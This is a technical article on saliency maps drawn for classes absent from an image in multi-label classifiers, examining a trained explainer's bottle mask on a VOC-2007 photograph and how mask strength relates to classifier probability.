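# Saliency maps for classes that are not in the image: what they reveal about a multi-label classifier

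## How a multi-label classifier scores classes, and how a saliency map is made for each

An image classifier is a model that gives a picture a score for every class on a fixed list. A multi-label classifier gives each class a separate probability, so it can predict several classes for one picture, or none. A saliency map is an array of values, laid out like the picture, that shows how much each region contributes to one class's score. Researchers mostly draw these maps for classes whose objects are in the picture, but they can also draw one for an absent class, meaning a class with no object in the picture. The map for an absent class sometimes highlights a region, though one would expect it to be mostly blank. The supplement to *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) includes a map for "bottle" that highlights part of a photograph with no bottle in it.

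A saliency map for "bottle" can highlight part of an image that has no bottle label for several reasons. The image may contain a bottle that the annotation leaves out. The procedure that draws the map may scale up faint values until they look bright. The map may hardly depend on the class, so that it marks whatever stands out in the image. Something in the image may look like a bottle, or one region may raise the scores of several classes at once. The classifier may also have learned that bottles tend to stand on dining tables, so that a table is enough to raise the bottle score. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the classifier computes the probability and how the map is computed, which are separate processes.

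### Separate probabilities for separate classes

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. A logit can have any size and either sign, so a further step turns it into a probability. A single-label classifier, which has to pick one class per picture, uses the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. A multi-label classifier uses the sigmoid:

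$$\sigma(z_c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_c}}$$

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a class can gain only if others lose. The sigmoid of a class depends on that class's logit and nothing else. Take a photograph of a cyclist and a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Logit | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| bicycle | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| bottle | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

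The sigmoid correctly gives both person and bicycle a high probability, whereas the softmax gives bicycle a low probability only because the image also contains a person.

If something in the photograph raises the bottle logit to 2.0, the sigmoid probability of "bottle" rises to 0.88 and the other two do not change. With the softmax, "bottle" would reach only 0.27, and "person" would fall to 0.45 and "bicycle" to 0.27. So a multi-label classifier can be badly wrong about one class while it stays right about all the others, and the mistake does not show in the other probabilities. It can also give every class a low probability. If all three logits were −3.0, each sigmoid probability would be 0.05, whereas each softmax probability would still be one third.

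The two kinds of classifier also learn from different losses, a loss being the number that training tries to make small. For a picture whose one label is class $t$, the softmax cross-entropy is

$$L = -\log p_t$$

and for a multi-label picture the binary cross-entropy is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,y_k \log \sigma(z_k) + (1-y_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $y_k$ is 1 if the label lists class $k$ and 0 if it does not. This amounts to $K$ yes-or-no questions with an averaged penalty. For the cyclist, with "yes" for person and bicycle and "no" for bottle, the three terms are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.05. Raise the bottle logit to 2.0 and its term goes to 2.13, while the other two stay where they were. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $(\sigma(z_k) - y_k)/K$, with no other class in it, so the error on "bottle" corrects the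 bottle logit alone. (The layers underneath serve all classes, and those do change.)

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, call this lack of competition between classes indispensable for training multi-label classifiers, but they also blame it for maps in which one region is bright for several classes. Labels of zero matter as much as labels of one, because an image labelled with two classes out of twenty also trains the classifier to give the other eighteen low probabilities. A classifier that gives an absent class a high probability therefore does so despite having been trained on many images without that class to score it low.

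### Two datasets and what their labels leave out

Two collections of photographs appear throughout this literature. One is PASCAL VOC-2007, a set of consumer photographs from Flickr that Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues released with annotations for a yearly competition. It has 9,963 images and 24,640 annotated objects, or about two and a half per image (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2018, *PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007*). Half of the images are used for testing. The 20 classes are person, six animals, seven vehicles and six indoor objects: bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa and television.

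COCO-2014 has 80 classes because the release omits 11 of the 91 categories listed in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). COCO-2014 images more often contain several classes. According to Chen and colleagues, only about a fifth of the training images carry a single label.

These classifiers learn from image-level labels, which list the classes in a picture but not where they are. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge* gives the question of the classification task as "is there an X in this image". If bottles usually appear with tables, a classifier that responds to tables will get many of the bottle labels right, and the labels don't show which part of the image is the bottle and which is the table. Both datasets also have object outlines for at least some images, which researchers use to grade saliency maps afterwards.

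### Maps computed from activations and gradients

The oldest of the three families of saliency map discussed here uses the network's internal activations. A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers and ends with a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid, for instance 14 by 14 cells, with high values where a particular visual pattern occurs. In many networks, global average pooling then replaces each feature map with its mean, and a final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these means.

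Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one can do the weighting before the averaging. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at a grid cell and $w_k^c$ for the final-layer weight that connects it to class $c$. The class activation map, or CAM, is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

The logit of class $c$ is the mean of $M_c$ over the grid plus a constant bias term. The CAM therefore shows how much each cell contributes to the logit. It is enlarged to the size of the picture to show which areas raised the logit and which lowered it.

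If a feature map responds to tall shiny shapes and has a large weight for "bottle", any tall shiny shape will show up in the bottle CAM, whether or not it is a bottle. Maps for different classes can also highlight different parts of the same picture. Zhou and colleagues drew the CAMs of the top five predictions for a photograph labeled "dome". The "dome" map was bright on the rounded upper part, while the "palace" map was bright on the flat part lower down. *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (2016) uses CAMs for classes other than the correct one to get an idea of which features the network has learned.

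CAM needs the pooling layer and the single final layer. VGG-16, one of the two networks that Stalder and colleagues explain, has several fully connected layers in that place. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, gets round this with gradients. The user picks a class. The method computes how much its logit would change with each cell of each feature map, and it averages these gradients over the grid to obtain one weight per feature map:

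$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad G_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of cells. The maximum with zero discards evidence against the class, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only positive evidence and thought that negative cells were likely to belong to other objects. For a network with the pooling layer, Grad-CAM gives the same weights as CAM.

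### Maps made by hiding parts of the picture

To make a perturbation map, one hides part of the image, runs the classifier again and measures how the class's score changes. This requires no access to the classifier's internals.

RISE does this at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, begin with a small grid, keep each cell with a fixed probability and black out the rest. They enlarge the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges and shift it by a random amount. The result is a mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 that multiplies the picture and so keeps some regions and hides others. After $N$ such masks $M_i$, the value of pixel $\lambda$ for class $c$ is

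$$S_c(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_c(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $p_c(I \odot M_i)$ is the probability of the class on the masked picture and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts it more simply: leave aside the soft edges, and the value of a pixel is the mean prediction over all masks that keep that pixel.

One can also search for the most telling mask instead of sampling thousands. The extremal perturbations of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area of the mask in advance, at 5% of the picture for example, and adjust its shape until the class's score is as high as it can get with the rest of the picture blurred:

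$$m_a = \underset{\text{area}(m)\,=\,a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \Phi_c(m \otimes x)$$

$\Phi_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $m \otimes x$ is the picture $x$ with everything outside the mask blurred. Fong and colleagues repeat the search for six areas between 5% and 80%. They then report the smallest area at which the score reaches a threshold, which in their experiments is the score on the untouched picture. They call this the preservation version. A deletion version searches for the region whose removal lowers the score the most.

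### Masks from a second network

Searching for a new mask for every picture is slow, so Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to predict the mask from the picture and a chosen class in a single pass. The network's loss has four terms. One favours a smooth mask and another a small one. The third rewards a high probability for the class when the classifier is given only the part of the picture that the mask keeps, and the fourth penalises any probability for the class when the classifier is given only the part that the mask hides.

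Stalder and colleagues built a network of this kind for multi-label classifiers and named it the Explainer. It takes only an image as input and outputs one mask per class, all at once (twenty on VOC-2007), from which the user picks the one of interest. The Explainer trains on the same images and image-level labels as the classifier, whose weights stay frozen.

Stalder and colleagues report that the Explainer takes 8 seconds on 210 VOC-2007 pictures with VGG-16, compared with 11 seconds for Grad-CAM, an hour and a quarter for RISE, and almost six hours for extremal perturbations. These times leave out training the Explainer, which takes up to 12 hours on that dataset. A trained mask can also be wrong about the classifier, because it is one model's prediction about another, whereas a CAM is calculated directly from the classifier's own activations.

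### A map for every class, whatever its probability

None of these methods requires the classifier to predict a class before drawing a map for it. The final layer has weights for "bottle", and the bottle logit has a gradient, whether the picture shows a bottle or a horse. Each method can therefore produce nineteen maps for absent classes from a VOC-2007 picture with a single object.

A Grad-CAM map is blank only if the weighted sum is zero or below in every cell of the grid. A RISE map is blank only if the class's probability is zero under every mask, but a sigmoid's output is always above zero. Suppose the probability of "bottle" averages 0.08 over the masks that keep the table and 0.02 over those that keep a patch of wall. Both values are tiny, but the table's is four times the wall's, so software that rescales the map before display will show the table as bright.

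An extremal perturbation of fixed area cannot be blank, because the search must select 5% of the image. Letting the area vary doesn't help much, because the mask then only has to reach the class's own score on the full image, which is usually low for an absent class. Of the methods described here, only the trained masks are meant to be nearly empty for absent classes, because the Explainer's loss penalises the area of masks for classes that the label does not list. A large bright region for an absent class is therefore more surprising in an Explainer mask than in a Grad-CAM map, where it needs little explanation.

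Published evaluations mostly leave out maps for absent classes. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on VOC-2007 and COCO-2014 with categories present in the image, and Fong and colleagues computed their masks for the correct class by default. A good score in these tests shows how well a method finds a dog that is in the image, but very little about its map for "dog" when there is none. The exceptions tend to be single pictures, such as one of two birds that Petsiuk and colleagues show. A ResNet-50 gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence in the RISE map for "person" was on the bird on the left. With a cut-off at 50%, the classifier would not have predicted a person.

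### What carries over to newer classifiers

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Many recent classifiers instead use transformers, which split the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Some take their features from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. RISE works on these models without changes because it needs only inputs and outputs. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes it as applicable to any vision-based model. *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis* (Radja, Djouadi and Tabia, 2025) notes that multi-label models have received comparatively less attention, and its own experiments are on text.

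Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that when a single linear layer follows average pooling, the logit equals the mean of the local logits, so the arithmetic behind CAM holds for transformer patches as well as convolutional features. With a nonlinear final stage, one can still compute local scores, but their mean no longer equals the logit. Karjauv trained linear layers on frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and other backbones with COCO images. Depending on the backbone, the local scores picked out the right class somewhere inside the object's outline in 51% to 94% of images. These layers learned from one label per image with softmax cross-entropy, so they are not quite multi-label classifiers.

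Saliency maps are least reliable about where the evidence for a class is. On ImageNet, a large collection with one label per picture, Karjauv counted how often the correct class scored highest in at least one grid cell outside the object's bounding box. This happened in 35% to 55% of images for three convolutional networks, and in about 90% for two transformer-based ones. When Karjauv covered the object, the transformer figures fell to between 36% and 38%. Covering an object produces an unusual picture, and Karjauv advises caution with such numbers, but a drop of more than 50 points suggests that much of the evidence in those background cells came from the object itself. A bright patch in a transformer's map can therefore be caused by something elsewhere in the picture.

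## A trained explainer that highlighted a bottle where there was none

One test photograph in the supplement to *What You See is What You Classify* has labels for a person and a dining table. The classifier, a VGG-16, gives "bottle" a probability of 60.38%, although there is no bottle in the picture. The Explainer also outputs a mask for "bottle", more than twice as strong as the one for the labelled table. Stalder and colleagues take this as a good sign because, on their reading, the mask correctly reflects the classifier's mistake. That reading holds only if the mask marks the region that raised the classifier's bottle score, and whether it does depends on what the Explainer could learn during training.

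### From one picture to twenty masks

Stalder and colleagues start with a VGG-16 or a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tune it on the multi-label task of VOC-2007 and freeze its weights. The Explainer is a second network with the architecture of DeepLabV3, which researchers normally train to assign a class to every pixel. Ready-made versions of DeepLabV3 have already learned from object outlines, so Stalder and colleagues train theirs from scratch. The Explainer has to learn to locate a bottle from image-level labels and the classifier's responses.

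For each of the twenty classes, the Explainer computes one raw number per pixel and applies a sigmoid to it, which gives a mask $s_c$ the same size as the picture. The twenty values at a pixel don't have to add up to one, so a pixel can be bright in several masks or in none.

During training, the labels split the masks into two groups. Write $Y$ for the set of labelled classes. At each pixel, the target mask $m$ takes the highest value among the labelled classes, and the non-target mask $n$ takes the highest value among all the others:

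$$m = \max_{c \in Y} s_c, \qquad n = \max_{c \notin Y} s_c$$

Suppose the labels are person and dining table. If the person mask is 0.9 at some pixel and the table mask is 0.2, then $m$ is 0.9 at that pixel. If the bottle mask is 0.6 at the same pixel, the chair mask is 0.3 and the other sixteen masks are close to 0, then $n$ is 0.6.

Each training picture $x$ goes through the frozen classifier twice, first as $x \odot m$, which keeps only the regions for the labelled classes, and then as $x \odot \tilde m$ with $\tilde m = 1 - m$, which blacks out those regions. The classifier never receives the picture masked with $n$.

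Once trained, the Explainer computes the bottle mask from the photograph alone, without the labels or the classifier. The classifier computes its 60.38% separately from the same photograph, so the two results need not agree on a new picture.

### The four terms of the loss

The Explainer's weights change so as to reduce a sum of four terms, in which the factors $\lambda$ are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts:

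$$L = L_c + \lambda_e L_e + \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_{tv} L_{tv}$$

The classification term $L_c$ is the binary cross-entropy used to train multi-label classifiers. Here it is computed from the probabilities $p = F(x \odot m)$ that the frozen classifier $F$ gives for the picture $x$ masked with $m$, and only the mask can change. The term is small when the visible part of the picture is enough for the classifier to find the labelled classes and reject the rest.

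The entropy term $L_e$ concerns the part that $m$ hides. With $K$ classes and $\tilde p = F(x \odot \tilde m)$,

$$L_e = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k$$

Stalder and colleagues want these probabilities to be as uniform as possible, so that the leftover picture holds no clue to the right class. If the person mask covers only the face and the classifier can still recognise a person by the legs, the second picture gives a confident answer, and the loss pushes the mask to grow. (For probabilities that add up to one, the term is lowest when all are equal. For separate sigmoid probabilities each part is lowest at $1/e$, or about 0.37, so a confident "no" costs something as well.)

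A mask that kept the whole picture would do well on both terms, so the area term $L_a$ limits its size. Let $\mathcal{A}(s)$ be the mean value of a mask over its $Z$ pixels. Then

$$L_a = \mathcal{A}(m) + \mathcal{A}(n) + \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{c \in Y} B(s_c)$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labelled classes. The function $B$ sets a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$ on the share of the picture that the mask of a labelled class may cover. To compute it, one sorts the mask's values from highest to lowest, calls them $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_Z$, and compares them with two ideal masks. The smaller, $q^{\min}$, has ones in its first $aZ$ places and zeros after that, and the larger, $q^{\max}$, has ones in its first $bZ$ places:

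$$B(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\max(q^{\min}_i - r_i,\,0) + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\max(r_i - q^{\max}_i,\,0)$$

In an image of 100 pixels with area limits of 5% and 30%, numbers chosen only for illustration, a mask with 20 pixels at full strength and the rest at zero has no penalty. A mask with 2 such pixels is three short of the minimum and has a penalty of 0.03, and one with 40 is ten over the maximum and has a penalty of 0.10. Masks of unlabelled classes have no such limits. *What You See is What You Classify* states that the area of $n$ should be small but not zero, but nothing in the formula keeps it above zero.

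The last term favours smooth masks by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{tv} = TV(m) + TV(n), \qquad TV(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(|s_{i,j}-s_{i+1,j}| + |s_{i,j}-s_{i,j+1}|\Big)$$

### Sixteen pictures with five masks each

To show the masks class by class, Stalder and colleagues picked eight random pictures from the VOC-2007 test set for VGG-16 and eight for ResNet-50. For each picture, they computed all twenty masks and ranked them by average mask activation (AMA), which is the loss term $\mathcal{A}$ applied to a single class's mask, times 100. They printed the five strongest masks, each with its AMA and the classifier's probability on the unmasked picture.

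The mask for the bottle has an AMA of 9.87, the same as a mask that is fully on over about a tenth of the picture and off elsewhere. In the networks' 224 by 224 pixel pictures, that area would fill a square with sides of about 70 pixels. A fainter mask over a larger area could have the same average.

The table shows six of the sixteen pictures, with figures from the May 2022 preprint. The later version of the supplement describes the bottle case in the same words. In each cell, the first number is the classifier probability in percent and the second is the AMA. A dagger marks the labeled classes.

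| Classifier | Strongest mask | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | person† 99.88 / 26.06 | bottle 60.38 / 9.87 | dining table† 22.58 / 4.49 | bird 0.48 / 2.10 | horse 0.06 / 2.06 |
| VGG-16 | sheep† 50.11 / 19.46 | cow 15.73 / 10.86 | television 0.00 / 2.84 | sofa 0.02 / 2.82 | motorbike 0.01 / 2.68 |
| VGG-16 | boat† 5.94 / 13.53 | bus 73.04 / 9.57 | car 1.37 / 8.86 | person 7.15 / 6.77 | train 1.32 / 4.29 |
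| VGG-16 | person† 90.38 / 18.27 | bottle† 9.14 / 12.87 | motorbike 0.22 / 1.48 | boat 0.47 / 1.41 | sheep 0.37 / 1.41 |
| VGG-16 | train 13.01 / 8.06 | potted plant† 11.27 / 5.01 | television 1.33 / 4.75 | person 8.28 / 4.56 | car† 15.31 / 4.00 |
| ResNet-50 | person† 76.80 / 22.79 | television 33.23 / 11.12 | sofa† 90.83 / 4.44 | chair 66.43 / 3.11 | dining table 4.12 / 2.71 |

In the bottle picture, the classifier's probabilities and the mask strengths rank the classes in the same order, from person down to horse. With a 50% cut-off, the classifier wrongly predicts a bottle and misses the dining table, and the mask strengths err in the same direction on both classes.

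Stalder and colleagues name two similar cases, the ResNet-50 picture in the last row and the picture of sheep, where "cow" has a probability of 15.73% and an AMA of 10.86, far above the three classes below it. They write that the probability and the AMA "usually correlate" and conclude that the masks are sensible even where the classifier fails. They say explicitly that the bottle is not in the picture, but for the other classes without a dagger, the figures show only that the label is missing.

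### Do strength and probability go together?

The supplement doesn't give a correlation coefficient, but its printed numbers are enough to calculate one. Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation, is about 0.85 over all 80 pairs. Much of this comes from the contrast between labelled classes, which mostly have a high probability and a strong mask, and unlabelled classes, which mostly have neither. Any decent classifier and any decent object finder would produce this pattern, even if the two were unrelated.

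The bottle case is among the 56 pairs without a label. For those pairs the correlation is about 0.56, but it drops to about 0.35 without the bottle and the bus. Of the 11 unlabelled classes with an AMA above 4, seven have a probability above 5%, compared with four of the 45 with weaker masks. These numbers are rough, because the cut-offs are arbitrary and the five pairs from one picture aren't independent. There still seems to be some relation for absent classes, though it is much weaker than the overall correlation.

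After the bottle, the bus is the best example supporting the paper's interpretation. For a picture whose only label among the five printed classes is "boat", VGG-16 gives "bus" 73.04%, and the bus mask has an AMA of 9.57. That is almost the same combination as for the bottle.

The same picture also has the clearest counterexample. "Car" gets a probability of 1.37% and an AMA of 8.86. The logits are very far apart, at about 1.0 for the bus and about −4.3 for the car, yet the two masks are nearly equally strong. Someone who saw only the masks would guess that the classifier had predicted both classes or neither.

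The chair in the ResNet-50 picture is a counterexample of the opposite kind, with a probability of 66.43% and an AMA of 3.11. Its mask is barely stronger than masks for classes that the classifier rejects. In the sheep picture, "television" has a probability that rounds to zero and an AMA of 2.84. In the chair's own picture, "dining table" has a probability of 4.12% and an AMA of 2.71. Stalder and colleagues cite the chair's picture as one of two that are similar to the bottle case. Their remark fits the television there (33.23%, AMA 11.12), but the chair has a much weaker mask, even though the classifier would predict it at a cut-off of 50%.

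Some of the mismatch is due to the measure. Stalder and colleagues point out that small objects produce a lower AMA than large ones. The ResNet-50 figures include one person with a probability of 77.13% and an AMA of 23.49, and another with a probability of 80.15% and an AMA of 5.68. The two probabilities are similar, so the fourfold difference in AMA probably reflects how much of the picture each person takes up. The chair may be small too. But size does not explain the car as easily, because its mask is large and its probability is tiny.

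Mask strength also varies with the classifier being explained. Dabkowski and Gal trained separate mask networks for three classifiers and found that the masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker model, were much stronger and slightly larger than the others. They suggest that AlexNet may need more evidence to classify correctly. An AMA of 4 may therefore mean different things for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but the calculations above pool the two without adjusting for this.

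Printing only the five strongest of twenty masks also introduces a selection effect, leaving out 240 of the 320 pairs. Because the list ranks classes by mask strength alone, it can omit a class with a high probability and a weak mask. The chair came fourth, only 0.40 points above the fifth class. If its mask had been a little smaller, this false positive, with a probability of 66%, would not have been printed. There may be others like it among the omitted pairs.

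Sixteen pictures are few, but there is plenty of material for a larger comparison. Stalder and colleagues report a precision (the share of predicted classes that match the labels) of 88.4% for VGG-16 and 85.2% for ResNet-50 on the VOC-2007 test set. Roughly one prediction in nine for VGG-16 and one in seven for ResNet-50 is therefore a false positive according to the labels. The Explainer could produce twenty masks for each of those pictures in very little time, and the masks would show how often a false positive comes with a strong mask.

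### What the loss rewards for an absent class

The correlation would be strong evidence for Stalder and colleagues' reading if the Explainer had learned to output a mask whenever the classifier gives a class a high probability. The formulas suggest that it learned something else, although Stalder and colleagues do not draw this inference.

Take a training picture with no bottle label. The bottle mask $s_b$ then affects the loss only through $n$, and $n$ appears only in the area term and the smoothness term. The part of the loss that acts directly on the bottle mask is

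$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_b} = \lambda_a \frac{\partial \mathcal{A}(n)}{\partial s_b} + \lambda_{tv} \frac{\partial\, TV(n)}{\partial s_b}$$

The loss on the bottle mask does not include the classifier $F$. Whether $F$ gives "bottle" 5% or 95% on this picture, training pushes the bottle mask to be smaller and smoother in the same way. No term rewards the mask for marking whatever $F$ mistakes for a bottle.

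A false positive for bottle during training affects the person and table masks rather than the bottle mask. The classification term includes $-\log(1-p_b)$, where $p_b$ is the bottle probability on the picture masked with $m$. Suppose something on the table raises the bottle score. If $m$ keeps it visible and $p_b$ is 0.60, this part of the loss is 0.92. If $m$ hides it and $p_b$ falls to 0.05, this part falls to 0.05. The loss therefore favours person and table masks that leave out the misleading object, and it still favours an empty bottle mask.

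So the Explainer must have learned to produce bottle masks from the pictures that do have a bottle label. In those, the bottle mask is part of $m$ and has to keep whatever makes the classifier predict "bottle" while hiding as much as possible of everything else. The Explainer learns to associate certain shapes and surroundings with the bottle mask, and these need not belong to the object itself (its masks for trains, for example, also cover the tracks). When a test picture contains something that looks the same, the bottle mask highlights it. The classifier learned "bottle" from the same pictures and labels, so the same thing is likely to raise its bottle score.

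In that case the two networks agree because they respond to a common cue. This would make the mask a useful hint, since a region that misleads one network probably misleads the other. But the mask would still be weaker than an explanation should be, because the two networks could also respond to different things in the photograph. The classifier might get its 60% from the table and the person together while the bottle mask lies on a glass, and the two numbers, 60.38% and 9.87, would be the same.

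One could find out by showing the classifier only the region in the bottle mask, then the picture without that region, and checking how the 60% changes. The supplement does not report this test. Stalder and colleagues left out classifier scores on masked pictures because the classifier never learned to handle heavily masked ones, and they mention that a completely black picture gets relatively high scores for all classes. Their concern is reasonable, although $L_c$ and $L_e$ rely on such scores throughout training. Filling the hidden part with a blurred copy of the picture, as extremal perturbations do, would at least avoid the black background. The paper's main masking experiment doesn't help either, because it measures only the probability of a class that is in the picture.

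The loss may also help explain the car mask on the boat picture. Because $n$ takes the maximum over all unlabelled classes, $\mathcal{A}(n)$ counts each pixel once. If the bus mask is already bright at a pixel, a fainter car mask there adds nothing to $\mathcal{A}(n)$, and training does not push it down unless it becomes the brightest. An Explainer could therefore learn to brighten the masks of several absent classes together wherever something looks vaguely like a vehicle. The AMA values don't show whether the bus and car masks lie on the same pixels, so this remains a guess.

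Another possible cause is that one network has to produce all the masks at once. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a multi-label classifier for medical images with built-in maps. In preliminary experiments, the same design, with one output channel per class, gave "inadequate class attribution" with several labels. The final model instead receives a code for one class and computes one map at a time. Attri-Net learns its maps differently, by generating realistic versions of an image without the finding, so the result may not carry over to the Explainer.

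### Could the Explainer be the better detector?

Sometimes the strongest mask does not belong to the class with the highest probability. Stalder and colleagues suggest that in these cases the Explainer might have learned to detect the objects better than the classifier.

Going by the printed classes, the Explainer's strongest mask and the classifier's highest probability are for different classes in three of the sixteen pictures. In the boat picture, the Explainer does better. Its strongest mask is for the labelled boat, while the classifier gives "boat" 5.94% and "bus" 73.04%. In the picture with a potted plant and a car, the Explainer does worse. Its strongest mask is for "train", which is not among the labels, while the labelled car has the highest of the five probabilities but the lowest AMA. In the third, the ResNet-50 picture with the chair, both networks rank a labelled class first.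 The Explainer ranks the person first and the classifier ranks the sofa first.

Of the two VGG-16 pictures with a strong bottle mask, one has a bottle in its labels, and the classifier gives the class a probability of 9.14%. The other has no bottle, but the classifier gives the class 60.38%. The AMA is 12.87 for the real bottle and 9.87 for the absent one, so the pictures are in the right order by AMA but not by probability. Stalder and colleagues describe the bottle class as very difficult for the classifier to detect.

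A proper test would check the labels of all test pictures on which mask strength and probability disagree. If the Explainer is the better detector, most of its strong masks with a low probability should mark objects that are in the picture. In the printed sample, 15 masks have an AMA of at least 4 and a probability below 50%, and six of them belong to labelled classes. This gives the idea little support, though some of the other nine may mark objects that the annotators left out.

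If the idea were right, it would be a problem for the method, because the better the Explainer became at finding objects by itself, the less its masks would reveal about the classifier. When the classifier gives "boat" 5.94%, a strong boat mask may outline a boat well, but it can hardly show which pixels led the classifier to predict one. In a summary for the Swiss Data Science Center, Stalder and colleagues write that the Explainer gives easy insights into a model's mistakes. To do that, its masks must reflect what the classifier responds to even when the classifier is wrong.

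### Training on the classifier's predictions

The other possibility they raise concerns the training. The final version of *What You See is What You Classify* explains, in a passage missing from the preprint, why the labels rather than the classifier's predictions decide which masks go into $m$. Stalder and colleagues preferred labels partly because these also produce masks for objects that the classifier misses, and partly because predictions require a cut-off. They grant that predictions might suit a classifier with many false positives on its training pictures, though theirs did not have many.

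If the Explainer were trained on the classifier's predictions instead of labels, a training picture in which the classifier wrongly finds a bottle would count as a bottle picture. The bottle mask would then be part of $m$, and the loss would reward it for keeping whatever raises the bottle score. If this Explainer still marked the same region of the bottle photograph, it would be more plausible that the region is the classifier's evidence. If the mask moved or vanished, the original mask probably came from what the Explainer had learned about labelled bottles.

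However, the experiment might show very little on the same training pictures. The classifier makes few false positives on them, so its predictions for absent classes nearly match the labels. One would have to train the new Explainer on pictures that the classifier has not seen, where the classifier makes more mistakes.

Later methods have used either the classifier's predictions or target labels to train the explainer. *P-TAME* (2025) trains a network to draw maps for a frozen classifier. It trains the map for the class that the classifier predicts, which it calls the model truth, and compares this to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. In *NEMt*, Møller, Amiri and colleagues (2025) started from a method that trained its explanation network without labels and added a loss that steers the masks towards target labels. They argued that medical uses, including multi-label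 classification, need an explanation for one particular output, and they tested their method on lung radiographs and skin images.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) takes a more direct approach that needs no second network. It fits a mask to a single photograph, keeping as few pixels as possible while the classifier's probability for a chosen class stays close to its original value. In one example, a small vision transformer gives a photograph of a sundae 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The "ice cream" mask keeps the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and the "chocolate sauce" mask keeps the brown drizzle over the top. On the bottle photograph, the same procedure would look for the smallest region that reproduces the 60.38%, whether or not the labels list a bottle. One could then compare that region with the Explainer's bottle mask. The sundae example shows that the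 procedure can separate two classes that are both in the picture, for a classifier with softmax probabilities, but a bottle that isn't there would be a harder case.

Maps for absent classes can also be computed on a larger scale. *What is Missing?* (2026) routinely computes maps for a class on pictures of other classes, which it calls non-target attribution. It does this to find features that count against a class when they are present. Ordinary maps miss these features because pictures of the class seldom contain them. The Explainer's masks could not show them either, since their values run from 0 to 1 and cannot express evidence against a class. A dark area in the bottle mask may therefore be irrelevant to the bottle score, or it may lower it.

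## Absent from the picture or only from the labels

Stalder and colleagues state that there is no bottle in their photograph. In the boat picture, where the classifier gave "bus" a probability of 73%, the only evidence that there is no bus is the labels. If a bus is parked on the quay behind the boat, the classifier is right and the labels are wrong. So before looking for a bias behind a map, one has to find out whether the object is really absent, and the labels aren't always enough to tell.

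### What counts as absent

An absent class has no object in the picture, but a class can be missing from the labels for other reasons.

The annotators may have overlooked the object. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues wanted to label every object in the twenty classes, and their annotators discarded pictures they could not label completely with confidence. Chairs were still hard to label. Everingham and colleagues note that chairs are defined by function rather than appearance, and that those in this dataset tend to be largely hidden behind other things.

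A rule may also exclude an object that is in the image. VOC annotators could flag an object as difficult, and the evaluation then skips it. The VOC guidelines count photorealistic objects on posters and signs, but not cartoons or symbols, and the labelling guide of CAM2, a project at Purdue University, has the same rule. A classifier that predicts "bottle" from a drawing of a bottle on an advertising poster is wrong only because of this rule, and would be right if the poster showed a photograph of the bottle instead.

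People sometimes cannot agree whether an object is in the picture. POPE, a benchmark built on 500 COCO pictures, tests whether models that answer questions about images can tell if a named object is present. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the benchmark's answers, with "ambiguous" as a third option. This option also covered disputed definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". They then removed the ambiguous cases from the benchmark, which seems right for any count of errors.

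### Eight combinations of picture, label and prediction

Ambiguous cases aside, an object is either in the picture or not, the label either lists it or not, and the classifier either predicts it or not. A benchmark compares the prediction with the label, but the classifier makes an error when its prediction differs from what is in the picture.

| Object in the picture | Label | Prediction | Benchmark result | Classifier error? |
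|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | true positive | no |
| yes | yes | no | false negative | yes |
| yes | no | yes | false positive | no |
| yes | no | no | true negative | yes |
| no | no | yes | false positive | yes |
| no | no | no | true negative | no |
| no | yes | yes | true positive | yes |
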